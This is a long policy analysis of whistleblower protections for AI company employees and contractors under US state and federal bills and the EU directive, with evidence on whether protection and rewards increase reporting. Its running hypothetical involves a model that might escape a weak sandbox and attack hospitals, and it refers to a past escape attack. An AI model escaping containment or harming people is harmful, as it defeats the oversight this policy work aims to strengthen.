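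The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress, would protect reports of an "AI violation", defined as a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the strongest proposal so far and note that courts haven't required an imminent catastrophe before a danger counts as substantial and specific.

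The sandbox engineer could probably meet the standard that courts apply to civil servants' warnings, because she can point to a particular weakness, a date for the test and the hospitals that an escaped model might reach. Before July 2026, a company could have said it was speculation that a model might break out and attack strangers, but that is harder to argue after the Hugging Face attack.

Her case would be much weaker if she believed only that models would eventually be able to escape any sandbox. Jacob Coxon's warning that AI companies could lose control of what they are building would have the same problem. The danger it describes is enormous, but a court could not easily tie it to a particular failure.

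Purely financial harm might not qualify either. If an escaped model could only copy another company's files, the engineer might struggle to show a danger to public safety, unless the files mattered to national security.

The wording could also leave the first person to notice a danger unprotected. The bill protects reports about a company's failure to respond, and a company that has just learned of a weak sandbox has had no time to respond. A court could reasonably find that running dangerous tests without checking the sandbox was itself a failure. But the engineer would have a stronger claim once her manager had heard the warning and decided to go ahead. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

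The bill also protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology, even if the reports don't describe a violation of law or a threat to public safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's security seems to fit this category well. The bill doesn't seem to protect his sharing a different document with three outside researchers, because they weren't among the permitted recipients.

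As under Sarbanes-Oxley, a dismissed employee would have to complain to the Labor Department before suing in federal court. She could recover twice her lost pay with interest, plus other damages and her legal costs. Someone who earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months would lose $600,000, so the company would owe her $1.2 million in back pay alone. Many AI researchers also own valuable shares, and a court would have to decide whether losing them counted as further damage.

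The bill appears to have a drafting gap on burdens of proof. Complaints to the Labor Department would follow the same burdens as Murray's case, but the bill doesn't say which burdens apply once a whistleblower moves to court. A judge might well use the same ones. Adding one sentence to the bill would settle the question.

The bill is clearer about contracts. Employees couldn't sign away these rights, and a company couldn't force them into arbitration first. The bill also forbids retaliation in the "terms and conditions" of someone's position after employment, which might stop a company from punishing a former employee for reporting by interfering with her shares. But it doesn't require companies to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

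### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

To get almost the same protections passed faster, Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons offered them in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Sayidali and colleagues praise the amendment for adding contractors, although S. 1792 already covers them.

Offering an amendment doesn't put it into the bill. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists dozens of amendments to the same bill that senators submitted that day. These amendments then lay "on the table", and the Senate might never act on them.

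The division titles in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) don't show whether the amendment survived. None of the nine titles in the 8 December text is about AI or whistleblowers, but a whistleblower section could appear under "Other Matters" or among the defence provisions. The bill was not yet law.

The draft Great American AI Act is narrower. According to Rep. Trahan's office, it would protect employees and independent contractors who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law. They could get their jobs back with double back pay, other damages and legal costs. The draft would protect an employee who reported that her company had ignored its safety framework, because ignoring it would be a federal violation. It would not protect the sandbox engineer, because nobody has broken a law in that case.

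The federal draft could reduce protection for some Californians. Section 1102.5 would still apply during the draft's three-year ban on state rules for AI development, because it is a general law. But if courts decided that SB 53's whistleblower rules regulated AI development, employees would lose the right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, and the draft wouldn't replace that right.

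### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member countries to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas. From 2 August 2026, those areas include the AI Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders, former staff and people who work for suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. LawAI thinks California should have protected relatives too, because both partners in many San Francisco Bay Area couples work in AI, and one could lose a job over the other's report.

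The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with the office afterwards. For about the first eight months, the directive did not protect people who used the tool to report breaches of the AI Act, though other EU rules might have covered some of their reports.

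The directive protects reports of breaches that have happened or are very likely to happen. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as serious and widespread threats to public safety. The sandbox engineer could argue that running the test would breach this duty. She would have to show reasonable grounds for thinking the danger was systemic, but she wouldn't have to predict 50 casualties. If the company had not released the model in Europe, it could reply that the duty didn't yet apply. Her protection is therefore plausible but uncertain.

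If she worked in Paris, she could bring her claim in a French court under the French law that implements the directive. From San Francisco, she could still send her concern to the AI Office, but European employment law would probably not help her if an American company dismissed her.

The directive sometimes lets people go public, which none of the American laws and bills written for AI allows. A person may do so if she reported to the authorities and they failed to take appropriate action in time, usually three months, or if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. If a dangerous test were due the next morning, the engineer might be able to go straight to a newspaper, as long as her warning concerned a breach the directive covers.

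### If she is a contractor, or tells an evaluator

Companies often hire outsiders to look for weaknesses in their models and safeguards, so a contractor could easily be the one who finds the hole in the sandbox. An employee who finds it might prefer to tell an evaluator such as METR, which would understand the problem faster than most government offices. The table shows whether each law or bill would protect the same warning in each case.

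| | Employee tells the government | Contractor tells the government | Employee tells an outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, because the harm is too small | No | No |
| Illinois AI act | No, for the same reason | No | No |
| Illinois general law | Probably | Depends on the working arrangement | Unclear |
| New York general law | Probably, after warning the company | Probably | No |
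| S. 1792 or the defence amendment, if enacted | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| Great American AI Act draft | No, because nobody has broken a law | No, for the same reason | No |
| EU directive | Possibly | Possibly | Only if the company uses the evaluator as a reporting channel |

California and Illinois exclude contractors from their AI whistleblower rules, even when the danger is catastrophic. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one developer on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee, but she would have to report the danger before knowing whether the court would agree. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have counted as employees any contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who dealt with serious AI risks.

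S. 1792 covers independent contractors, but it might not cover some people who work for a contracting firm. It protects internal reports to someone at the worker's own employer. Suppose a testing firm pays the engineer and sends her to work at a developer. She could safely tell her boss at the testing firm, but the bill might not protect her for telling the developer's head of security, who could fix the sandbox. She could avoid this problem by reporting to a regulator or a member of Congress.

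Staff of an unpaid evaluator have even less protection. METR's staff at Anthropic don't work for Anthropic or take its money, so if they warned the government, S. 1792 wouldn't stop Anthropic from ending their access in retaliation. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation either, even for helping a government investigation.

Every one of these laws and bills also limits who may receive a report, which is an obstacle for employees who want to talk to an evaluator. Under S. 1792, an employee could argue that an evaluator inside the company was "working for the employer" and had authority to investigate. That argument would be strongest for an evaluator that the company paid and directed, and weakest for METR, whose refusal of payment is one reason to trust its findings.

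This gap is especially awkward in Illinois, where the act requires yearly audits but doesn't list the auditor among the people a covered employee can safely report to. If an auditor asked the engineer what worried her, she would be safest under that act telling the attorney general instead.

She could tell both the attorney general and the auditor, but only her report to the attorney general would be protected. The company could say it had dismissed her for giving confidential information to the auditor, and her case would then depend on the company being unable to prove it.

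## Do protection and payment bring out more wrongdoing?

Whistleblower laws are based on the idea that more people will report wrongdoing if they are protected or paid for doing so. It is too early to test this at AI companies, since California's rules for AI whistleblowers have applied for less than a year. The evidence comes from other industries, and most of it concerns fraud.

### Thirty well-known cases

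*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses past whistleblowing cases outside AI to work out how a government office for AI whistleblowers should operate. The 30 cases were drawn at random from Wikipedia's and the Government Accountability Project's lists of notable whistleblowers. They run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker typically spent 1.5 to 3 hours per case on interviews, news reports and academic sources, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and the wrongdoing. They give ranges where the sources left some cases unclear.

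At least 26 of the 30 seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least ten also held a grudge, and eight had some financial motive. Motives are hard to judge from interviews because most people would rather look principled than greedy. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts. The small role of money is weak evidence against rewards, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them.

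Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment. Between 20 and 30 percent unjustly lost their jobs, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing hurt the careers of about half and helped those of at least 17 percent. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually went outside it. Fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 43 percent, and at least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

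None of these percentages is a rate for whistleblowers in general. Suppose 1,000 employees report problems and their employers punish 100 of them. If 30 of the punished employees become famous, but only 20 of the other 900 do, a sample of famous cases would suggest a retaliation rate of 60 percent when the true rate is 10 percent. Beri and Baker's lists also leave out people who kept quiet or whose reports went nowhere, so the sample can't show what makes someone speak up or succeed. Because the sample has only 30 cases, chance alone could easily move a figure of 60 percent by 17 points in either direction.

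### Who uncovers corporate fraud?

Starting from the wrongdoing instead of the whistleblower avoids part of this problem. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) collected 216 alleged frauds at large US companies that led to shareholder lawsuits between 1996 and 2004. They filtered out suits that looked frivolous, then read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought the fraud to light. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

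Managers or directors revealed about a third of the frauds themselves. The table shows who revealed most of the other 152.

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| The press | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as the aviation and drug agencies | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
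| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers | 3% |

Employees found the largest share of the fraud cases, but only narrowly, and five other groups each found at least a tenth. If frontier AI is similar, a country that relied on insiders alone would miss a great deal of wrongdoing. Auditors had good reason to keep quiet, because half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15 percent of those whose client's fraud came to light in some other way. Journalists who broke such stories tended to do better in their careers than colleagues in similar jobs.

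Dyck and colleagues compared industries and found evidence that the prospect of payment encourages employees to expose fraud. Healthcare companies get much of their income from the government, so an employee who exposes a fraud there can often bring a qui tam suit and keep a share of the recovery. Employees revealed 41 percent of the healthcare frauds but only 14 percent of those in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry's companies. But the sample contains only 27 employee whistleblowers, and healthcare may differ from other industries in unmeasured ways.

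The results for legal protection are less encouraging. After Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, the share of frauds that employees revealed fell from 18 to 13 percent. This doesn't prove the act's protections failed, because auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent over the same period, which would shrink everyone else's share even if just as many employees came forward. The data also end only about two years after the act passed.

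Still, protection might plausibly do little, because a law can stop a company from dismissing someone but can't make colleagues friendly or a manager generous with promotions. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

### What larger rewards did

The best evidence on payment comes from three court rulings that made whistleblowing more lucrative in some parts of the United States but not in others. One ruling let a whistleblower recover more than the amount in the original complaint. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses the rulings to study 5,138 whistleblower suits filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. It compares the courts each ruling affected, before and after the ruling, with courts it didn't affect.

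Larger expected rewards led to 6.9 percent more suits. The Justice Department also spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average case, and the share of suits it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3 percent. This suggests that the extra money didn't mainly attract people with nothing useful to say, since officials would probably have dismissed their suits quickly. The researchers found no matching fall in suits at other courts, so whistleblowers don't seem to have simply moved their cases to courts where they expected larger rewards.

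This is much stronger evidence than the comparison between industries, because the timing of a court ruling has little to do with how much fraud there is. But it measures the effect of raising an existing reward. Offering one for the first time could have a much larger effect, or a smaller one if few employees know about it.

Dey and colleagues also examined what happened to the whistleblowers. In more than a third of the lawsuits, employees said the company had dismissed them, and in only 21 percent they said it had not retaliated. The researchers then ran background checks and compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. Up to ten years later, the whistleblowers' yearly income was $5,500 to $6,500 lower. The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for more than 20 years.

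The finding is reassuring, but the researchers estimated each person's income from the median in their neighbourhood, so a whistleblower who lost her salary and stayed in her house would look unharmed. $140,000 is about three years' pay for an ordinary employee, but it would do little for someone with millions of dollars in AI shares.

### Do companies change their conduct?

A suit may recover money without stopping the wrongdoing. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, tested for this in four groups of suits over Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. For each group, he compared spending on the type of treatment that whistleblowers said providers were overbilling with spending on a blend of other treatments. The two had been rising in much the same way until the first suit.

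The four groups of suits produced $1.9 billion in settlements. Over the five years after they began, Medicare spent about $18.9 billion less on the suspect treatments than the comparison predicted, after subtracting extra spending on substitutes. By comparison, enforcement cost the whole federal government less than $108.5 million in 2018. Some of the savings came from providers nobody had sued, so whistleblowers seem to have changed behaviour well beyond the companies they worked for.

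These were among the largest successful cases, and the ratio of savings to settlements varied widely between them, so an average suit may save much less. Leder-Luis could measure the change only because Medicare has a billing record for every treatment. There is no comparable record of how carefully AI developers test their models.

### What the SEC pays

The SEC runs the reward programme most likely to pay an AI employee today, but it covers her only if her company has broken securities law, for example by misleading investors. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), whistleblowers qualify if they volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. They receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money the agency collects.

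The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. It awarded just over $60 million to 48 people, down from more than $255 million to 47 people the year before, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers*. The earlier total included one award of about $98 million shared by two people. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that awards more than doubled in the latest fiscal year.

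Excluding tips from the two prolific senders, the SEC made roughly one award for every 300 tips in 2025. Awards often come years after the tip, so this ratio isn't exactly the chance of being paid, but most tips earn nothing. The SEC may also have less money to share with whistleblowers in future. Its enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal year 2026 and the money it obtained fell to about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

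### One employee's choice

Leder-Luis assumes that a whistleblower sues if the chance of winning, multiplied by her share of the money, exceeds her costs. That leaves out conscience, which mattered to nearly everyone in Beri and Baker's sample. With conscience included, an employee would report if:

p × A + V > q × L

p is the chance that her report earns an award, and A is the size of the award. V is how much she would give up to help prevent the harm, given that her report might make no difference. On the other side, q is the chance of retaliation, and L is how much she would lose from it.

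Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer would lose $4 million in shares and $1 million in pay if the company dismissed her. She puts the chance of dismissal at 30 percent, so her expected loss is $1.5 million. She would give up $500,000 to help prevent the harm, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her report will lead to a fine. These figures are invented, but the shareholding is realistic in size for a senior employee.

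| Situation | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does she report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection and no reward | $500,000 | $1.5 million | No |
| A law halves the chance of retaliation | $500,000 | $750,000 | No |
| The law also lets her recover $3 million of her loss | $500,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| No legal protection, but anonymity cuts the chance of retaliation to 5 percent | $500,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
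| No protection, but she would get 20 percent of a $1 million fine | $520,000 | $1.5 million | No |
| No protection, but she would get 20 percent of a $100 million fine | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | Yes |

Protection can reduce both q and L. The threat of a lawsuit may discourage a company from retaliating, and damages make up for some of the loss if it retaliates anyway. But damages she might receive ten years later are worth much less than $3 million today, and a law that doesn't cover lost shares would leave most of her loss uncompensated.

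Anonymity mainly lowers q, and in this example it is the cheapest way to do so. It works less well on a team of four, where a manager can guess who complained. It can also make a later retaliation claim harder to prove.

A reward raises A without making retaliation less likely. A small reward could even reduce reporting. Beri and Baker discuss the worry that payment crowds out moral motives, on which the experimental evidence is mixed. In the example, a share of a $1 million fine adds only $20,000 to her expected gain. If the prospect of payment made reporting feel less like a duty, and V fell by more than $20,000, she would be less likely to report than with no reward.

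V also depends on whether she expects anyone to act on her report. If she is sure that nobody will, V is close to zero however much she cares about the harm. An agency that visibly follows up on reports could therefore get more of them without paying anyone.

Real people don't follow this calculation exactly. Someone whose shares are most of her wealth may treat the risk of losing them as far worse than an expected loss of $1.5 million. But Daniel Kokotajlo risked at least $1.7 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, with no prospect of a reward, so V is evidently very large for some people.

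The number of people who know also matters. If ten employees know about a skipped test and each has an independent 20 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 89 percent. With two employees, it is 36 percent. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes ready to use for checking compliance with AI rules, but call their effectiveness unclear, largely because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

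### False reports, skipped channels and delay

Critics of rewards expect them to attract people with weak or invented claims. Dey and colleagues found no sign that the extra suits were weaker than usual, but fewer than 30 percent of the suits whose court records they examined ended in a settlement. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) treated a similar figure as grounds for concern in an earlier version of the research, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*. Some of the failed suits presumably made true claims that were hard to prove.

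Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little damage as long as they fail, because companies still have a reason to obey the law if only real violations lead to penalties. They are right about companies' incentives, but they understate the work of checking reports. Someone has to read every tip, and few officials could tell a serious warning about a model from a mistaken one. If two people can send the SEC 12,000 tips in a year, a handful of people could overwhelm a small AI office.

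Another worry is that employees will go straight to the government for the money, and companies will lose the chance to fix problems early. This would be a loss, given the evidence that companies with busier internal hotlines face fewer lawsuits. But Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards did not reduce the share of employees who had complained internally before suing, and their estimate was precise enough to make a large fall unlikely. They saw only cases that reached a court, so they can't tell how many problems companies solved without a lawsuit. The SEC tries to limit the risk by allowing larger awards for people who also report internally.

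The most serious objection to rewards for AI whistleblowers seems to be that they can encourage delay. When a reward is a share of the penalty, and the penalty grows with the harm, a whistleblower earns more by waiting. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its loss. If a company overcharges the government by $10 million a year, and the whistleblower's share is 20 percent, each year she waits could add $6 million to her reward.

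The existing programmes discourage this. The False Claims Act bars a claim that repeats an earlier one, so anyone who waits may lose the whole award to a colleague who files first. The SEC can cut an award for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in fiscal year 2025. Those cuts show that some people do wait, though fear could explain their delay as well as greed could. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least two-thirds of the people made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing.

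A year's delay in reporting may be tolerable for overbilling, but a model could cause a catastrophe in much less time. If Congress added a 20 percent reward to the FRONTIER Act's daily penalties of up to $1 million, each day an engineer kept quiet about a skipped weapons test could raise her reward by as much as $200,000, unless someone else reported it first.

### Why percentage rewards fit AI badly

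A reward set as a percentage of a fine pays nothing if there is no fine, and the most useful safety warnings may prevent one. If the engineer with the faulty sandbox warns the government and the company repairs it in time, there may be no violation to punish. She would then get nothing, although she may have prevented $100 million of damage. If she reports only after the model has escaped, and the company pays a $100 million fine, a 20 percent reward would bring her $20 million.

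A developer that skips a promised weapons test can at least be fined before anyone gets hurt. But California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a 30 percent reward for reporting one violation would be at most $300,000. Under a threshold like the SEC's, which requires sanctions of more than $1 million, a single violation would earn the whistleblower nothing. The engineer in the table would need to expect a fine of more than $50 million for a 20 percent reward to make up for the risk to her shares.

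A whistleblower may receive no money even if the case succeeds. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC recognised a whistleblower who had explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and saved its staff a good deal of time. It paid the whistleblower nothing because it had not collected any money in the case by the time of its decision.

Beri and Baker recommend fines large enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law, and suggest that AI whistleblowers may need a larger share of the fine than the SEC gives. These changes would help an employee who reports a clear violation, but not the sandbox engineer, whose report would not lead to a fine.

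Leder-Luis notes a milder version of the same problem in healthcare, where a whistleblower's pay depends on past fraud and not on the future fraud her suit prevents. She may therefore gain too little from exposing a small fraud, even one that would have continued for decades. Leder-Luis suggests also paying whistleblowers a share of the later savings, which Medicare could estimate from its bills. To do the same, an AI agency would have to estimate the cost of an accident that never happened, and the company would probably argue that there would have been no accident anyway.

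## How should protection be designed if outside checks depend on insiders?

Insiders often help outside checks in ways that no reward programme would pay for. For example, when an auditor asks where a company keeps its test results, an engineer mentions that one set seems to be missing. The auditor might have found the gap alone, but only after searching many files.

Other outsiders depend on insiders too. A plaintiff's lawyer has to know roughly which documents to ask for, and a regulator with the power to inspect still has to decide where to look. Anthropic gives evaluators access to information that it says it can't publish, but the evaluators may miss a problem that nobody on the staff mentions.

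A law that meets these needs would have to protect contractors as well as employees. It would have to cover reports of crimes, of dangers that break no law, and of a single odd fact that the person reporting it can't interpret. It would also have to protect people who disclose information in answer to a routine question, whether they are speaking to the authorities or to a private organisation.

The table compares three sets of recommendations for such a law. The first two date from 2025. The third comes from *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), the best-practice guide that AIWI published in July. Ganz and Koch also helped to write the second set, so its agreement with the third carries less weight than it appears to.

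| | Institute for Law & AI | Wilson and colleagues | Ganz and Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs protection besides employees? | Contractors, unpaid advisers, outside testers | Contractors, unpaid advisers, interns, board members, people who help a whistleblower | Contractors, evaluators' staff, board members, former employees, job applicants, some relatives |
| Which dangers count? | Substantial and specific ones | Significant risks to public welfare | Dangers to public health, safety or national security, whatever the cause |
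| Do broken public promises count? | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| What must the speaker believe? | A good-faith belief is enough | A reasonable belief, which includes honest mistakes | What someone with similar expertise would reasonably believe |
| Who may hear the report? | Government and people inside the company | The same | The same |
| Should the law protect going public? | Warns against it for dangerous capabilities | Not if it reveals trade secrets | No |
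| Should government run a special office? | Yes, or a hotline | Not mentioned | Any agency that receives reports needs AI expertise |

None of the three names a private evaluator among the people who may hear a protected report.

### Who needs protection, and from whom?

All three would protect contractors, whom California and Illinois leave out of their AI whistleblower rules. This would put little burden on employers, because they could still punish a contractor who stole their secrets.

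Evaluators' staff are harder to protect because the developer doesn't employ them. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes two amendments to the federal bill of the same name. The first would protect anyone to whom a developer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. The second would extend the bill's ban on retaliation to any company that can influence such a person's work through a written contract, even if the company doesn't pay them. Under these amendments, a METR researcher could sue Anthropic if it ended her access because she had warned the government.

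Congress has had to widen a whistleblower law before. According to Gitau and colleagues, narrow readings of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases. Many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the act to cover subsidiaries in 2010.

The proposed wording may be too broad, though. A developer might give hundreds of business customers early access to a new model, and any of them could claim the developer had cut them off for complaining. Congress could avoid most such claims by covering only people who receive access to assess safety.

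The usual remedies also work poorly for evaluators. Double back pay is worth nothing to a researcher whose own employer never stopped paying her. A court order restoring her access would be more useful. Gitau and colleagues also propose fining companies up to 1 percent of their worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $50 million, compared with $10,000 under California's law.

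Employees and former employees need remedies that match how AI companies pay people. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If a court compensated a dismissed engineer only for lost salary, she would still lose about $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity, so they want the law to mention equity explicitly. They would also let foreign employees stay in the country temporarily, because someone who loses her visa along with her job may have to leave before a court hears her claim.

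### Dangers, broken promises and mistakes

All three sets of recommendations support protecting people who report serious dangers, even when no law has been broken. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) compares AI with online file sharing. When Napster started in 1999, nobody was sure whether it was illegal. By the time the courts had decided, newer sites were using slightly different technology, and the legal argument began again.

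There is less agreement on how serious the danger must be. Ganz and Koch would accept California's casualty and damage threshold as a fallback, but without its list of qualifying causes. The Institute for Law & AI points out that this list leaves out, for example, terrorist attacks with conventional explosives.

"Substantial and specific danger" seems the best of the available standards. Courts have decades of experience with it, and it excludes general worries without setting a fixed casualty threshold. Employers have good reason to want that exclusion. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that over a thousand staff at top AI companies signed a letter in July calling for slower development. If signing it made someone a protected whistleblower, a company could hardly reorganise a team without risking a lawsuit.

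The federal bill adds the condition that the company failed to respond appropriately to the danger, which Gitau and colleagues would delete. Under this condition, a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

Wilson and colleagues would also protect someone who reports that her company broke a public promise about safety. This would help the engineer with the missing weapons test, who can tell that the company broke its promise but not whether the model is dangerous. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (April 2025) warned California against the similar-sounding idea of protecting reports of danger only if the company had also violated its own policies. That rule would give companies a reason to adopt weaker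 policies.

Wilson and colleagues' proposal creates a much weaker version of the same incentive. A company would gain little by promising nothing, because it would still have to tolerate reports of danger.

The law also has to specify how certain the speaker must be. Suppose a model scores zero on a biological safety test because it refused every dangerous request. A recruiter who hears about the score might reasonably think the model failed, but the biologist who designed the test knows what zero means. If both reported a danger, Ganz and Koch's standard would protect only the recruiter. That seems fair, although the standard is less helpful when experts disagree.

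The standard a whistleblower must meet to be protected should probably depend on who receives the report. A mistaken report that an official keeps confidential takes a few hours to check, but the same mistake in a newspaper could ruin a product launch. Good faith could therefore be enough for a confidential report to government, with a reasonable belief required for wider disclosure.

Beri and Baker suggest that a government office could advise people on whether they have reasonable cause before they report. AIWI already runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. A legislature could make official advice more valuable by treating anyone who honestly relied on it as having a reasonable belief.

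### The employer's case for secrecy

Employers have serious objections to broad protection, some of which concern public safety as well as profit. Anyone who receives a copy of a model's weights could remove its safeguards, and a court order could not reliably recover every copy. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if the law protected all disclosures about frontier models, a company could obtain its rivals' weights and methods by poaching their staff.

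Other secrets are much smaller. An engineer might be able to explain a better training method in two sentences, so she could take it to a competitor without copying anything. A foreign intelligence service could recruit her and tell her to pose as a whistleblower if caught.

Evidence of a danger can be dangerous to disclose. For example, the most convincing proof that a model's safeguards fail may be the exact prompts that defeat them, and anyone who reads those prompts can use them.

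Employers can also argue that safety teams need to discuss tentative concerns freely. A researcher may message her colleagues that a test looks broken, then change her mind a few hours later. If any colleague could show her message to an evaluator, she might stop writing down her early doubts. The team would then catch fewer mistakes, and the evaluator would have fewer records to review. Nobody seems to have measured this effect at AI companies, but it is plausible.

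Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use them to punish the people who sent them. This encourages people to admit mistakes to an outside body. An AI law could encourage similar candour by forbidding evaluators to name individual employees in their reports or to quote passing remarks as a team's conclusions.

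In response to the fear of leaks, Wilson and colleagues write that there are few examples of whistleblowers harming a company by revealing its trade secrets. In those few, the secret was part of the wrongdoing. At the blood-testing company Theranos, for example, whistleblowers revealed that the technology didn't work. This record is reassuring evidence about laws like the current ones, which mostly protect confidential reports to officials. It is much weaker evidence about a law that protected disclosures to anyone, because few people have had that protection.

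### Limiting who hears a secret and what people copy

One compromise is to make protection depend on who receives the report. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the federal bill to California's law partly because it covers more people and more kinds of disclosure while safeguarding employers' interests. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that legislators could go further and protect only reports to one designated government office. Companies would then know where their secrets might go, but employees would have no other protected way to report if that office was slow or too friendly with the industry.

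Wilson and colleagues would also extend federal trade secret immunity, which currently requires a suspected violation of law, to information about significant risks to public welfare. An employee could then share confidential test results with an official if they showed a serious danger, even if no law had been broken. This carries some risk because some officials will later work for AI companies, but much less than disclosure to the press.

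The three sets of recommendations barely cover what an employee may copy. A sensible rule would let her copy only documents that her job already allows her to open and that her report needs. The engineer with the missing test, for example, could show that it didn't happen by copying one checklist, without copying the model weights. A ban on all copying would let a dishonest company delete the evidence before anyone asked for it, while a right to copy anything relevant would let someone download a whole database and claim to be looking for evidence.

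She could sometimes avoid copying even that. A standard program can turn a file into a short string of characters, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the file. She could give an official the checklist's name, location and hash, and the official could demand the file and check whether it still matched. A mismatch might come from an innocent change, such as a routine update, and the method wouldn't help if the company deleted the file. But it would make secret tampering riskier, and the hash itself wouldn't reveal the company's methods.

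Limits on copying do nothing about secrets that people carry in their heads. For those, the law can only restrict whom they tell.

### When should the law protect going public?

Ganz and Koch's guide recommends against protecting public disclosure because such protection would be "unprecedented in the US". Less than two weeks later, Ganz, Koch and two co-authors took a different position in proposed amendments to the federal bill. Gitau and colleagues would protect an employee who goes public if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious.

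The later position seems better, and the claim about precedent is too strong. Federal civil servants already have some protection for talking to reporters, as the case of the air marshal Robert MacLean showed. But an employee can't easily tell when a channel has failed. An attorney general's silence may mean that nobody read her report, or that investigators don't want to alert the company.

A law could reduce the harm from a wrong guess by protecting the disclosure of only what the public needs to know. The engineer could say that her company claimed to have run a weapons test, that she found no results, and that she told the attorney general two months ago. She couldn't publish the test questions or the company's internal files. Her statement might still harm the company if the results turned up later, so before going public she should have to ask the attorney general whether anyone was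 looking into her report.

### A government office that can understand the report

Confidential channels are useful only if the recipient can judge the information and act on it. Bullock and Arnold expect that, by default, there will be no clear chain of command for passing a whistleblower's warning to the people who need it. They recommend a secure government hotline or office with procedures for receiving, sharing and acting on reports. Companies would also benefit, because officials used to handling secrets are less likely to leak them.

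A central office could also connect reports from people who don't know about each other. Wilson and colleagues describe Boeing employees who had each seen safety hazards but couldn't show how widespread the problem was. One missing test at an AI company could be a filing error, but if three teams separately reported missing tests before the same launch, the office would have good reason to investigate.

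The main difficulty is staffing. The SEC's whistleblower office has had only 30 to 50 people for tens of thousands of tips a year, according to Beri and Baker. An AI office might receive far fewer tips, but a larger share would need an expert. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) explains that federal conflict-of-interest rules make AI experts hard to recruit, because many of them own equity in AI companies. Relaxing those rules here would be a mistake, since an official with a million dollars in a developer's shares shouldn't decide whether to investigate it. The office could instead employ a few permanent experts and borrow others from government testing centres.

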